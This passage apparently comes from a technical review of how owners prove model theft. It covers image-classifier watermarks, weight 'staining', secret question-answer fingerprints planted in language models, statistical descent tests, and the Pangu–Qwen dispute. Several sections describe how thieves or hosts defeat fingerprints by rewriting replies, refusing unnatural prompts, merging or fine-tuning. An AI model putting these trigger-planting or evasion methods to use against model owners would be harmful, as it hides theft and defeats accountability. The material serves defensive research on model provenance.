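| Exponential weighting | 82 | 84 | 89 | 63 | 98 |
| Entangled marks | 96 | 42 | 5 | 21 | 95 |
| Blended pictures | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Exact pixel patch | – | – | 99 | 98 | 98 |

An owner does not need every label to match. With 100 random labels and ten classes, 75 matches are overwhelming evidence, so the first mark still identified the stolen model after pruning and MOTH. Dehydra left only about 15 matches, which is too few to prove theft because an unmarked model reaches 15 or more about 7% of the time. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

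Fine-tuning raised the entangled marks' match rate from 87% to 96%. Wen and colleagues suggest that further training on ordinary pictures strengthens the units that the mark shares with the main task. But sharing units did not protect the mark from pruning or from two of the three reconstruction attacks.

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for entangled marks. To embed such a mark, the owner slightly changes an ordinary picture and gives it a new label, so the classifier has to learn a boundary between the two versions. The thief makes large changes to ordinary pictures, labels them at random and trains the model on them, mixed with correctly labelled pictures. This moves many boundaries at once, including those that hold the mark, so the thief doesn't need to find the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the entangled mark's success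 rate by 91 percentage points and the model's accuracy by about half a point. The thief needed the model's weights and 5% of the ordinary data.

Xiao and colleagues propose to avoid those boundaries by teaching the classifier a new class. They collect varied pictures from outside the model's normal subject, label them all as one class and train the model to group them together. The mark no longer depends on the small difference between a picture and its altered copy.

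Each of these designs did well against the attacks its inventors tried, but several later failed against attacks designed to defeat them. The exact pixel patch has the best results in the table, but the three attacks there are older than the design, so none was designed to defeat it. Qiu and colleagues tested one countermeasure, in which the thief adds noise to every incoming picture so that the patch no longer matches exactly. Enough noise to reduce the matches to 15% also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 63%.

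### Staining a finished model

All the marks described so far require training, and the more durable ones work best when the owner adds them from the start. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write a trigger directly into a few weights of a finished classifier. This method, called staining, needs no training data, and a company can use it to give every customer a differently stained copy of the same model.

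Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that reaches a chosen layer when the model receives picture x. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1, with as many entries as φ(x).
2. Start from any picture and adjust its pixels to make v·φ(x) as large as possible. The result is the trigger x*.
3. Replace one little-used unit in the layer with a detector, whose output before the activation function is δ + (Δ − δ) · v·φ(x) / v·φ(x*).
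4. Set the detector's outgoing weights so that the model predicts a chosen class whenever the detector is active.

Here Δ is the response the owner wants for the trigger, and δ is a negative resting value. With Δ = 1 and δ = −1, the trigger gives −1 + 2 = 1. An ordinary picture whose v·φ(x) is a quarter of the trigger's gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which relu turns into zero, so the detector has no effect on the answer.

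The method relies on a property of spaces with many dimensions, where a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any fixed one. Sutton and colleagues use this to limit the chance that an ordinary picture sets off a randomly drawn detector. When φ(x) has many entries, d, their first bound is approximately

P(v·φ(x) > t) ≤ V / (d · (t − ‖μ‖)²)

where t is the detector's threshold, μ is the average of φ(x) over ordinary pictures and V is the total variance of its entries. The bound applies only if t is larger than ‖μ‖. If V is 50, d is 1,000 and t exceeds ‖μ‖ by 2, the chance is at most about 1.25%. More dimensions or a stronger trigger make it smaller.

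A second bound applies to a detector that is already in place and depends only on how many ordinary pictures the owner tests and how many set it off. If none of 2,000 independently drawn pictures sets it off, the bound is about 4.3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 46,000 pictures without a false alarm. The detectors did much better in practice. Sutton and colleagues drew 40 or 50 detectors for each layer they tested in four widely used vision models, and no ordinary picture produced a stronger response than the trigger.

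These bounds limit how often the stain disturbs a customer's ordinary pictures, not how often an owner would accuse an innocent competitor. An unrelated model contains no detector but may still put the trigger in the chosen class by chance. With one trigger and ten classes, a randomly chosen label would match one time in ten. To get odds like those in the earlier calculation, an owner would need many triggers with independently drawn labels, and therefore many detectors.

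Pruning might also remove the detector, because a unit that stays inactive on ordinary pictures can look useless. Sutton and colleagues offer a variant that adds the random direction to a working unit, so that pruning the unit would damage the model. But their method for making the model return a chosen label, which an owner can check through an ordinary interface, starts from the separate, inactive detector and is therefore more exposed to pruning.

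Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that anybody who has a model's weights, including a thief, can add their own stain in the same way and then claim the model. A stain is therefore weak evidence of ownership unless the owner can also prove that theirs is older.

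## Secret questions for identifying language models

The owner of a language model can adapt Adi and colleagues' secret triggers by using questions instead of pictures. The owner sends the questions to a suspect service and compares the replies with a prepared list of answers. A match can be stronger evidence than it is with a classifier, because a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands rather than from ten labels. But matches are harder to recognise, because a model may reword its answer or choose its words partly at random.

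Owners can train a model to give an odd answer to a chosen question. They can also leave the model unchanged and search for questions that it already answers differently from other models. Researchers call both kinds of question "fingerprints".

### Planting a question and its answer

Two schemes from 2024, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain and Hash, set the pattern for planting secret question-and-answer pairs in a model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner asks the model to decrypt a message and adds a hint that this is a fingerprint message. The owner trains the model to reply with a fixed sentence that ends in a secret word, and to apologise when the message is any other random string, so that strangers rarely trigger the secret reply by accident.

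Chain and Hash uses uncommon questions in ordinary English and pairs each with a random word as its answer. For a question about the function of a bougainvillea's thorny branch, the expected answer is "Every". A hash computation selects the word, which makes it harder to invent a question-answer pair after seeing a model's output.

A random answer to a natural question forces training to work against what the model has learned, and this can damage its other answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore choose answers that are unusual but sensible. Their scheme, Perinucleus, works as follows:

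1. A language model writes short, natural questions, such as "What is the official language of Germany?"
2. For each question, the owner's model gives a probability for every token that could begin the answer. The owner ranks the tokens and sets aside the most probable ones until they account for 80% of the total.
3. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random. In the example, the usual answer is "German" and the planted answer is "Deutsch".
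4. The owner fine-tunes the model on all the pairs.
5. To check a suspect, the owner sends it the questions and counts how many replies match.

Suppose in step 2 the model assigns probabilities of 70% to "German", 12% to "The", 5% to "Deutsch", 3% to "It" and 2% to "Standard". The first two add up to 82%, so the owner picks from the other three. Before training, the planted answers had an average probability of 1.4%.

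Fine-tuning raises these probabilities by minimising

Σᵢ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its planted answer. A pair adds about 4.3 to the sum when its answer has a probability of 1.4%, and about 0.1 when the probability reaches 90%. Two measures protect the model's other abilities. The owner mixes in text that the original model wrote, which makes up a quarter of the training data. After each training step, the owner also averages the new weights with the original ones, giving the originals three quarters of the total.

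The random choice in step 3 limits false accusations. An unrelated model cannot favour all three candidate tokens at once, so on average it matches at most a third of the planted answers. If the owner asks M questions and requires more than m matches, the probability of accusing an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/3)²)

With 10 questions and a threshold of 6, this limit is 24%, which is far too high. With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, it is about 7 in 10 million. The real risk should be much lower, because an unrelated model will usually give one of the common answers that the owner set aside.

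### Why owners need many pairs

As with secret pictures, every check reveals the questions it uses, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues advise owners to assume that each question-and-answer pair works only once. Further training also erases some pairs, so owners need spares.

Perinucleus makes a large reserve of secret questions possible. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 question-answer pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When they used random answers to natural questions instead, the scores dropped significantly after 256 pairs. In another test, more than 60% of 8,192 planted pairs survived further training on Alpaca, a public collection of example instructions and answers.

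Protecting the model's abilities makes the pairs less durable. With 1,024 pairs and both protective measures, the model scored 61.1 on a set of benchmarks and kept 77% of its pairs after the Alpaca training. Without the measures, it scored 58.0 and kept 97%.

Owners need the most question-answer pairs when they license a model to several companies and plant different pairs in each copy, so that they can trace a leaked copy to its licensee. Licensees can defeat this by pooling their copies and sending each question to all of them. A planted question gets an odd answer from one copy and normal answers from the rest, so the group can return the majority answer or refuse to reply.

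Nasery, Hayase and colleagues respond by planting each pair in a random selection of copies. If every copy in the group happens to hold the same pair, they all give the planted answer, so the group sees no disagreement. For every pair that works, the owner gives a point to each licensee whose copy holds it, then suspects the licensee with the most points.

If each copy holds a given pair with probability p, three copies share about M·p³ of the M pairs. In simulations with 2,048 licensed copies and p = 0.243, the owner almost always identified one of three colluding licensees once M exceeded 2,048. With M = 2,048, each copy holds about 500 pairs, and the three colluders share about 29. An innocent licensee's copy typically holds only 7 of those 29. With M = 128, the colluders would share about two pairs, and about 120 innocent licensees would hold both of them.

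The number of pairs needed rises very quickly with the size of the group. But large groups are unlikely, because a group that runs four copies for every request pays four times as much for computing.

Planting a separate set of pairs in every copy also takes a lot of training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network that takes a description of a pair and outputs the weight changes that plant it. The paper counts a pair as present if the reply is similar enough to the expected text to give a p-value below 0.05. An unmarked model would pass such a test about one time in 20, so an owner with hundreds of licensees would need a much stricter threshold before accusing any of them.

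### Searching for questions instead of planting them

After a model's weights leak, its owner can no longer plant anything in the stolen copy, but can still search the original for distinctive behaviour. Researchers first did this with image classifiers. IPGuard, a method from 2019, looks for pictures near the boundary between two labels and records the labels that the owner's classifier gives them. An independently trained classifier has a different boundary and often gives different labels. As with a robust watermark, the pictures must not lie too close to the boundary. *SIF* (2026) traces similar methods for language models back to this work; they search by changing words rather than pixels.

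ProFLingo (2024) applies the idea to common-knowledge questions. The owner searches for a short string of tokens that, placed in front of the question, makes the model answer wrongly, for example that the sun rises in the north. An unrelated model should still answer correctly. A similar method, TRAP, searches for strings that make the model return a chosen number. TRAP was designed to recognise one exact model, so it often misses models derived from it.

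Wu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to avoid comparing free text. For each question, the owner picks an option that the model considers unlikely and searches for a string of tokens that makes the model choose it. If the model gives this option a probability q, its log-odds are L = log(q / (1 − q)). The question's score is the smaller of L with the string and −L without it, and the owner keeps the question only if the score exceeds a preset minimum. For an option that rises from 5% to 90%, these values are 2.2 and 2.9, so the question scores 2.2. The search stops as soon as the score is high enough, because stronger strings also began to change the answers of unrelated models.

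Wu and colleagues tested 20 questions for each of four models. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The AUC averaged 0.986 for their questions, compared with 0.888 for ProFLingo and 0.793 for TRAP.

Even with a high AUC, an owner can wrongly accuse an unrelated model. For Llama 3, derivatives gave 45% of the target answers on average, or about nine out of 20, while unrelated models gave 29%, or about six. If an unrelated model matches each answer independently with a probability of 29%, it will match nine or more out of 20 about 9% of the time. To make false accusations rarer, the owner would need to ask more questions or set a higher threshold, which would miss many derivatives.

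Commercial services can weaken the signal further. When Wu and colleagues queried a protected Llama 3 model through one such service, the model gave only 29% of the target answers. Three unrelated models gave between 0 and 12%.

### Survival under fine-tuning

Published results on how well secret questions survive fine-tuning contradict each other, sometimes for the same scheme on the same model. The table shows the percentage of secret questions that still worked after further training. The first six rows come from *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the next two from *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and UltraChat are collections of example instructions or conversations.

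| Model | Further training | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain and Hash | ProFLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | ShareGPT | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 12.5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | ShareGPT | 87.5 | 10 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 37.5 | 0 | – |
| Mistral | Dolly, 5,000 examples | 100 | 0 | – |
| Mistral | UltraChat, 5,000 examples | 100 | 0 | – |
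| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 100 | – | – |

After further training, models keep anywhere from 0 to 100% of their Instructional Fingerprinting pairs. The amount of training explains some of this variation. Xu, Tian and colleagues trained for two passes over each collection, including all 15,000 examples in Dolly, whereas Xu, Zhao and colleagues used only Dolly's first 5,000. The model also matters, since two passes over ShareGPT left 87.5% of the pairs in Qwen2.5 and none in Llama 2.

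Neither explains why the first and last rows differ, because both studies trained Llama 2 on Alpaca. The two teams may have planted the pairs differently. Xu, Tian and colleagues used a version that relies on ordinary fine-tuning, while Xiong and colleagues describe one that also trains an adapter to make the pairs more durable. The number and size of the training steps could also matter. The matching rule could too, because a check for the whole fixed sentence fails if one word changes, while a check for the secret word alone may still succeed.

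The results for Chain and Hash agree much better, with almost every pair lost. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues tested a similar design, with natural questions and random answers, and 40% of 1,024 pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Only 9% survived when they protected the model's other abilities while planting the pairs.

ProFLingo does well in the table partly because it plants nothing in the model that training could erase. But its questions must reach the model unaltered. When Xu, Tian and colleagues deleted 5% of the characters in each question, ProFLingo's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 100% to 26%, while Instructional Fingerprinting still worked on 95% of its questions.

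KinGuard trains the model on more than 300 short texts about six invented people in two families. The owner gives a suspect model the first half of a text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the second half. After fine-tuning, the marked Llama 2 model had AUCs between 62 and 98%, compared with 55% for an unmarked Llama 2 model. The lowest score, after fine-tuning on Dolly, was only slightly better than the unmarked model's.

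### Merging and quantisation

A thief can also merge a stolen model with another model of the same architecture, most simply by averaging their weights. The two papers led by Zhenhua Xu disagree here as well. *KinGuard* reports that merging quickly erased both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain and Hash from Llama 2. *DNF* also found Chain and Hash fragile, as Mistral lost most pairs once the marked model contributed about half of the mixture, but it found Instructional Fingerprinting much more robust. The experiments merged Llama 2 with a model specialised in mathematics, and Mistral with its own instruction-tuned version.

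DNF's own planted questions combine a recognisable style, such as Shakespearean English, with a hidden cue in the wording. When the marked model was merged in equal parts with another model, between 87 and 100% of the questions still worked. When it contributed only 30%, the share that worked ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model and the merging method.

The AUC for Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions stayed at 1.0 at every mixing ratio they tried. This test was easier than it looks, because they merged the protected base model with a model that the same developer had made from it, so even a mixture containing little of the protected model still descended from it.

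*KinGuard* and *DNF* do not test quantisation. Quantisation should threaten planted pairs less than fine-tuning does, because a well-memorised answer is much more probable than the next most likely token. But this gap shrinks as the owner plants more pairs. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that the average probability of a planted answer falls as the number of pairs grows.

### A host who tries to avoid detection

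In the tests above, the thief modifies the model but does not interfere with its replies. Nasery, Contente and colleagues studied a more determined opponent, a host who has the weights and can alter each reply before the customer sees it. They assumed that the host knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions, and that the host has no other model of equal quality, since a host with one would have little reason to steal.

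In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights, the host made every secret question fail for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash, Perinucleus and ProFLingo. It made 94% of the questions fail for EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels, and 65% for DSWatermark, which trains the model to favour certain words when it writes about a chosen subject.

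The schemes failed because of four weaknesses, and several schemes had more than one:

- **Exact matching.** If the owner looks for particular words, the host only has to keep those words out of the reply. *Construction-Driven Injection*, a scheme published ten months later, still checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer.
- **Overconfident answers.** A model usually gives a memorised answer a much higher probability than it gives ordinary text. The host can see this and interfere only with suspicious replies, so most customers notice nothing.
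- **Unnatural questions.** Strings found by search often look like gibberish, and a host can refuse to answer them.
- **Leaked statistics.** Traces of the secret behaviour can appear in replies to unrelated prompts, where a host can learn to recognise them. About 35% of the texts that a DSWatermark model wrote from unrelated prompts showed its pattern.

The host could avoid detection with little loss in the model's performance. On four benchmarks, the model lost less than 6% of its score in the attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain and Hash and Perinucleus, about 8% with DSWatermark, and almost nothing when the host only refused unnatural questions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues mainly tested chat models, so models that reason at length or use tools might behave differently.

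Some headline figures depend on strict matching. When the owner accepted the expected word anywhere in the reply, the host's success against Chain and Hash fell from 100% to 95%, so about six of 128 questions would still have worked. If an unrelated model gave each expected word one time in 1,000, the chance of six or more matches would be about 5 in a billion, so six matches would still be strong evidence for the owner. If it gave each word one time in 20, about six matches would be expected by chance.

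EditMF held up better when the owner asked each question in four different ways. About 30% of its 16 planted facts, or roughly five, then survived in a Llama model. Since these facts name characters from novels that do not exist, five correct answers would be hard to explain by chance. DSWatermark also kept much of its value, because 35% of the marked replies still had p-values below 0.01, compared with about 1% expected from an unmarked model. The attacks defeated eight schemes under their usual matching rules but only weakened the other two.

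A thief who has other good models can use them to filter replies. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a service that runs several models together and compares their candidate replies. The other models were never trained on the planted answer and assign it a low probability, so the service tends to discard it. Thieves can also try to erase planted pairs from the weights before offering the model to anyone. An earlier method, MEraser, does this with two phases of fine-tuning.

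### Schemes designed to withstand such a host

One response is to accept approximate matches. Xiong and colleagues use a small secret network to turn ordinary sentences into coded strings, and train the language model to recover the sentences. A judge sends a coded string to the suspect model and accepts any reply that is close enough to the original sentence. The model also learns to add redundant information to its reply, so that the judge can reconstruct the sentence if the host changes parts of the reply.

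Xiong and colleagues tested this against opponents who adapt to the scheme. In one test, thieves obtained a secret question and its answer and trained the model to forget them. In others, the host deleted words from the reply, replaced them with synonyms or paraphrased it. The check kept working in all these tests, while earlier schemes failed. But the coded strings look nothing like normal questions, so a host that filters inputs could probably recognise them. The mark also lowered Mistral's score on a set of language tasks from 64% to 55%.

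Other researchers have made the questions more natural. A common measure of naturalness is perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Measured with one model, the average perplexity was 11,249 for ProFLingo's questions, 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting and 15 for the KinGuard texts. KinGuard also does not depend on a fixed answer. Xu, Tian and colleagues checked that generic prompts do not bring out the planted material, but they did not test a host who rewrites replies to avoid a match.

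DNF's questions are less conspicuous than those of Instructional Fingerprinting, but they all have the same planted reply. A host who learned that reply from one leaked question could block all the others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tried to reveal the reply with simple prompts, and none worked.

Wu and colleagues made their questions look more natural by spreading the optimised tokens through the text instead of placing them all at the front. They then gave half of the secret questions to an opponent, who fine-tuned the model to stop giving the target answers. With enough training, none of the leaked questions worked, but at least 80% of the unleaked ones still did when the tokens were spread over eight places. This supports keeping some questions in reserve, although the opponent did not also alter the model's replies.

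A third approach, described in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and needs no secret answers. The suspect model replies to the prompts, and the owner's model and several unrelated reference models then calculate the probability of each token in the replies. A trained network compares the patterns in these probabilities and predicts whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to the references. The method needs only text from the suspect, because the owner can run all the models that calculate the probabilities.

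The reference models help because any model can easily predict some text. For one reasoning model, using only the probabilities from the owner's model identified 72% of derivatives with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the full method identified 93%. Across six protected models, the full method's detection rate ranged from 54% to 100%. Quantised copies remained very similar to the original, while fine-tuned and merged ones were harder to recognise.

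Yang and colleagues leave the problem of adaptive opponents to future work. A host cannot filter out the method's prompts because they look like any other user's, but it could rewrite the replies and so change the text that the method measures. Because the method can flag independently developed models, they recommend using the result as supporting evidence rather than definitive proof.

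## Statistical tests of whether one model descends from another

An owner who planted nothing in a model can still test whether a suspect model descends from it. Training starts from random weights and usually uses the data in a random order, and both leave traces in the finished model. A competitor that trained its own model from scratch drew different random numbers, so its model should match these traces only by chance. The owner can calculate the probability of such a match, called the p-value, and so knows how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model. A similarity score alone does not provide this error rate.

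### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are independent by comparing their weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the models started from independently drawn random weights. Models that meet this condition count as independent whatever else they share, even if they were trained on the same text with the same program or one was distilled from the other's answers.

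The test relies on the fact that reordering a layer's hidden units does not change what the model computes:

1. The owner chooses a score for how closely two sets of weights agree position by position, such as the distance between them.
2. The owner scores the original model against the suspect.
3. The owner makes 99 copies of the original, puts the hidden units of each in a new random order, and scores every copy against the suspect.
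4. The owner ranks all 100 scores. If the original agrees best with the suspect, the p-value is 1/100. If it comes 40th, the p-value is 40/100.

The p-value is exact because hidden units have no natural order. The random starting weights are equally likely to come out in any order, and ordinary training methods treat all units alike. Reordering the units before training therefore gives the same result as reordering them afterwards:

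π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰))

Here θ⁰ is the list of starting weights, A is the training procedure and π is the reordering. The owner's training was just as likely to produce any of the shuffled copies as the original. If the suspect model is unrelated, the original is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. But if Birch fine-tuned Alder's weights, the hidden units in Birch's model are still in Alder's order, so Alder's original will match it much better than the shuffled copies do.

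The guarantee depends only on how the owner trained its own model, so not knowing how the suspect model was trained does not raise the risk of a false accusation. The guarantee does not hold for a few training methods, such as one that uses a different step size for each position in a layer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires a more general proof, which Zhu and colleagues also give.

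With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however strong the evidence. To reach smaller values, Zhu and colleagues pair the hidden units of the two models so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They then measure how well the pairing preserves the units' positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (h·(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between two paired units. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, ρ is 1, and for a random pairing it is usually close to 0. In a layer of five units where the third and fourth have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible pairings score at least this high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 4%. Real layers have thousands of units, and a standard formula converts ρ into a p-value instead of counting pairings. Each layer gives a separate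 p-value, and Zhu and colleagues combine them into one.

### Results on public models and on Miqu-70B

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related by descent or a common ancestor. The tests identified all 69, including the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The p-value for that pair was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. When Zhu and colleagues paired the units of four independently trained models with Llama 2's, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88.

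Comparing against shuffled copies matters more than the choice of score. The paper that introduced Instructional Fingerprinting rejected the distance between two models' weights as evidence, because some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues reliably separated related from unrelated pairs using the same distance, by comparing it with the distances obtained with shuffled copies.

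Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models, the original Llama and Amber, than to its descendant CodeLlama.

Zhu and colleagues also compared Miqu-70B, the Mistral model leaked in January 2024, with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The p-value was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models with the same architecture gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test does not show the direction of descent, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, months before the leak.

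### Matching units in a rearranged copy

Shuffling Birch's hidden units after fine-tuning means they are no longer in Alder's order, so the p-value will look ordinary and the test will miss the theft. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that matches units by activity instead of position.

This test uses the matrices G and U found in many language models. For every token, each hidden unit produces one number from its row of G and another from its row of U. The owner runs their own model and the suspect model on the same texts, records these numbers and matches units across the models twice, once by their G numbers and once by their U numbers. If the suspect model is a copy in which unit 7 was moved to position 2,051, both pairings should link 7 with 2,051. The test result is the rank correlation between the two pairings, which should be low for unrelated models.

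Zhu and colleagues conjecture that anyone who reorders the rows of G must reorder the rows of U in the same way to keep the model's output. They have not proved that the test gives a true p-value, but across the 141 unrelated pairs its values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would. Every related pair scored at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. At four points in training, the test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. At least one of four random values would be as low as 0.03 about 10% of the time, so the last result may be chance.

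The test can also detect descent after a layer's original weights have been replaced. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a layer twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to reproduce the old layer's output. The test still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2.

Because the test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, it works across different architectures and can show which parts a developer reused. Meta had reported that it made the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify which layers Meta had kept, and found that the 8,192 hidden units remaining in the first layer came from throughout the original 14,336.

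Flipping the sign of every weight in U and D may still defeat the test as Zhu and colleagues describe it. The output stays the same, but matching units no longer look alike. An owner could probably prevent this by ignoring the sign when comparing units.

### Recovering the training order from a model's answers

Alder cannot use these tests as long as Birch offers only a text interface. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs no access to weights. A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing under the newer text. Similarly, language models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than those from early in training, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning.

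Alder would run the test as follows:

1. Alder draws a random sample of its training texts and looks up when its own model saw each one.
2. It obtains the log-probability that Birch's model assigns to each text.
3. It subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. It calculates the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

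If Alder shuffled its data at random, the texts could just as well have come in any other order. An unrelated model's probabilities can correlate with the actual order only by chance, even if its developer trained it on exactly the same texts. For n texts and a rank correlation ρ, the strength of the evidence is

t = ρ·√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.02 and n = 100,000, t is about 6.3, and an unrelated model would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ of reaching this value. With the same correlation over 1,000 texts, t is 0.63 and the p-value is about 0.26, which is too high to show that one model descends from the other. The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, Alder would need about 40 million texts to reach a t of 6.3.

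A good reference model makes the test much more sensitive. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference. It fell to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a reference that was the same size as the tested model and trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Even a reference with 410 million weights, about a seventeenth of the tested model's size, gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. An owner could therefore train a small reference model at a fraction of the cost of training the original.

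### How well the training-order test works

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training data and its order are public. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in nearly every case. The detailed results contain seven exceptions (six according to the abstract), four from Pythia and three from OLMo. The OLMo exceptions were still clear detections, with p-values below 10⁻⁴.

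The test failed or gave only weak evidence for three of the Pythia derivatives, all with 1.4 billion weights. Their loss on text like the original training data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. At a loss of 4.5, a model typically assigns the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability it would at 3. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only because they had become much worse. That decline may not deter every thief, since one of the three was a finance model, and its customers may not care how well it predicts general text.

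Further training on general text did not remove the trace left by the order of the training data. One OLMo model was trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass over the data, and a test based on the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For another model, trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, but this test used 256 million tokens of queries, four times as many as the first.

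The test exposed a mistake in a model's documentation. A widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights is labelled as trained on data with duplicates removed. Its answers showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91), but they did correlate with the order of the original data (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰), so the developers almost certainly trained it on the version with duplicates.

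If a service does not reveal probabilities, the owner can send the opening of a training text and check whether the model continues with the right token. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an unmodified OLMo model with three million openings and one reply to each, and got a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is weaker but still useful evidence. They estimated that querying a commercial model with 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices and would typically bring the p-value below 10⁻³.

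The test depends more on the owner's records than on its budget. The owner must have shuffled the training data at random and kept both the texts and their order. The whole method can be public, and the owner need not have changed the model. But to convince an outsider, the owner has to disclose some training data, which many companies avoid for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. The outsider would also need to know that the owner did not invent this order after seeing the suspect model's answers.

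Sometimes an owner has only text that a suspect model may have written, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of finding the training order in such text:

- They counted phrases that the text shared with each part of the training data. This needed several hundred thousand tokens before the p-values became consistently low, even for an unmodified model.
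- They repeated the last part of training with the data in a different order and checked whether the text was more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014.

Retraining needs far less text but much more computation. In experiments with very small models, it also stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as was used in the original training.

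### Dataset inference

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the training data in a simpler way. As Kuditipudi and colleagues describe it, the owner holds out some data before training and later compares the suspect model's performance on the training data and the held-out data. Suppose Alder divides a collection of customer letters at random and trains on only one part. A model that has learned nothing from the letters should predict both parts equally well, apart from chance. If Birch's model has an average loss of 2.40 on the training letters and 2.50 on the others, it has probably learned from the training letters, directly or through Alder's model.

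The data Alder set aside must stay private. If Birch gets it, Birch can train on it too and remove the difference. Alder therefore can't publish the evidence without making it useless in the next dispute. A much larger set might still work after being published, but Alder would have to plan for it before training and give up data that could have improved its model.

Dataset inference also depends on who else had the training data. If Alder trained on public web pages, a competitor's model trained independently on the same pages could show the same gap. The training-order test avoids this false alarm because two developers who shuffle the same pages separately will get different orders. If only Alder has the data, a gap is much stronger evidence, though Birch might have stolen the letters rather than the model.

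### Pangu and Qwen

Public disputes have relied on much weaker evidence than any of these tests provide. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own model, trained on 13 trillion tokens.

Their evidence was a comparison of attention weights. In each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then correlated each Pangu curve with the matching Qwen curve. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

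According to *modelDNA*, Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the accusers' repository went offline, and the argument continued in the international press with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

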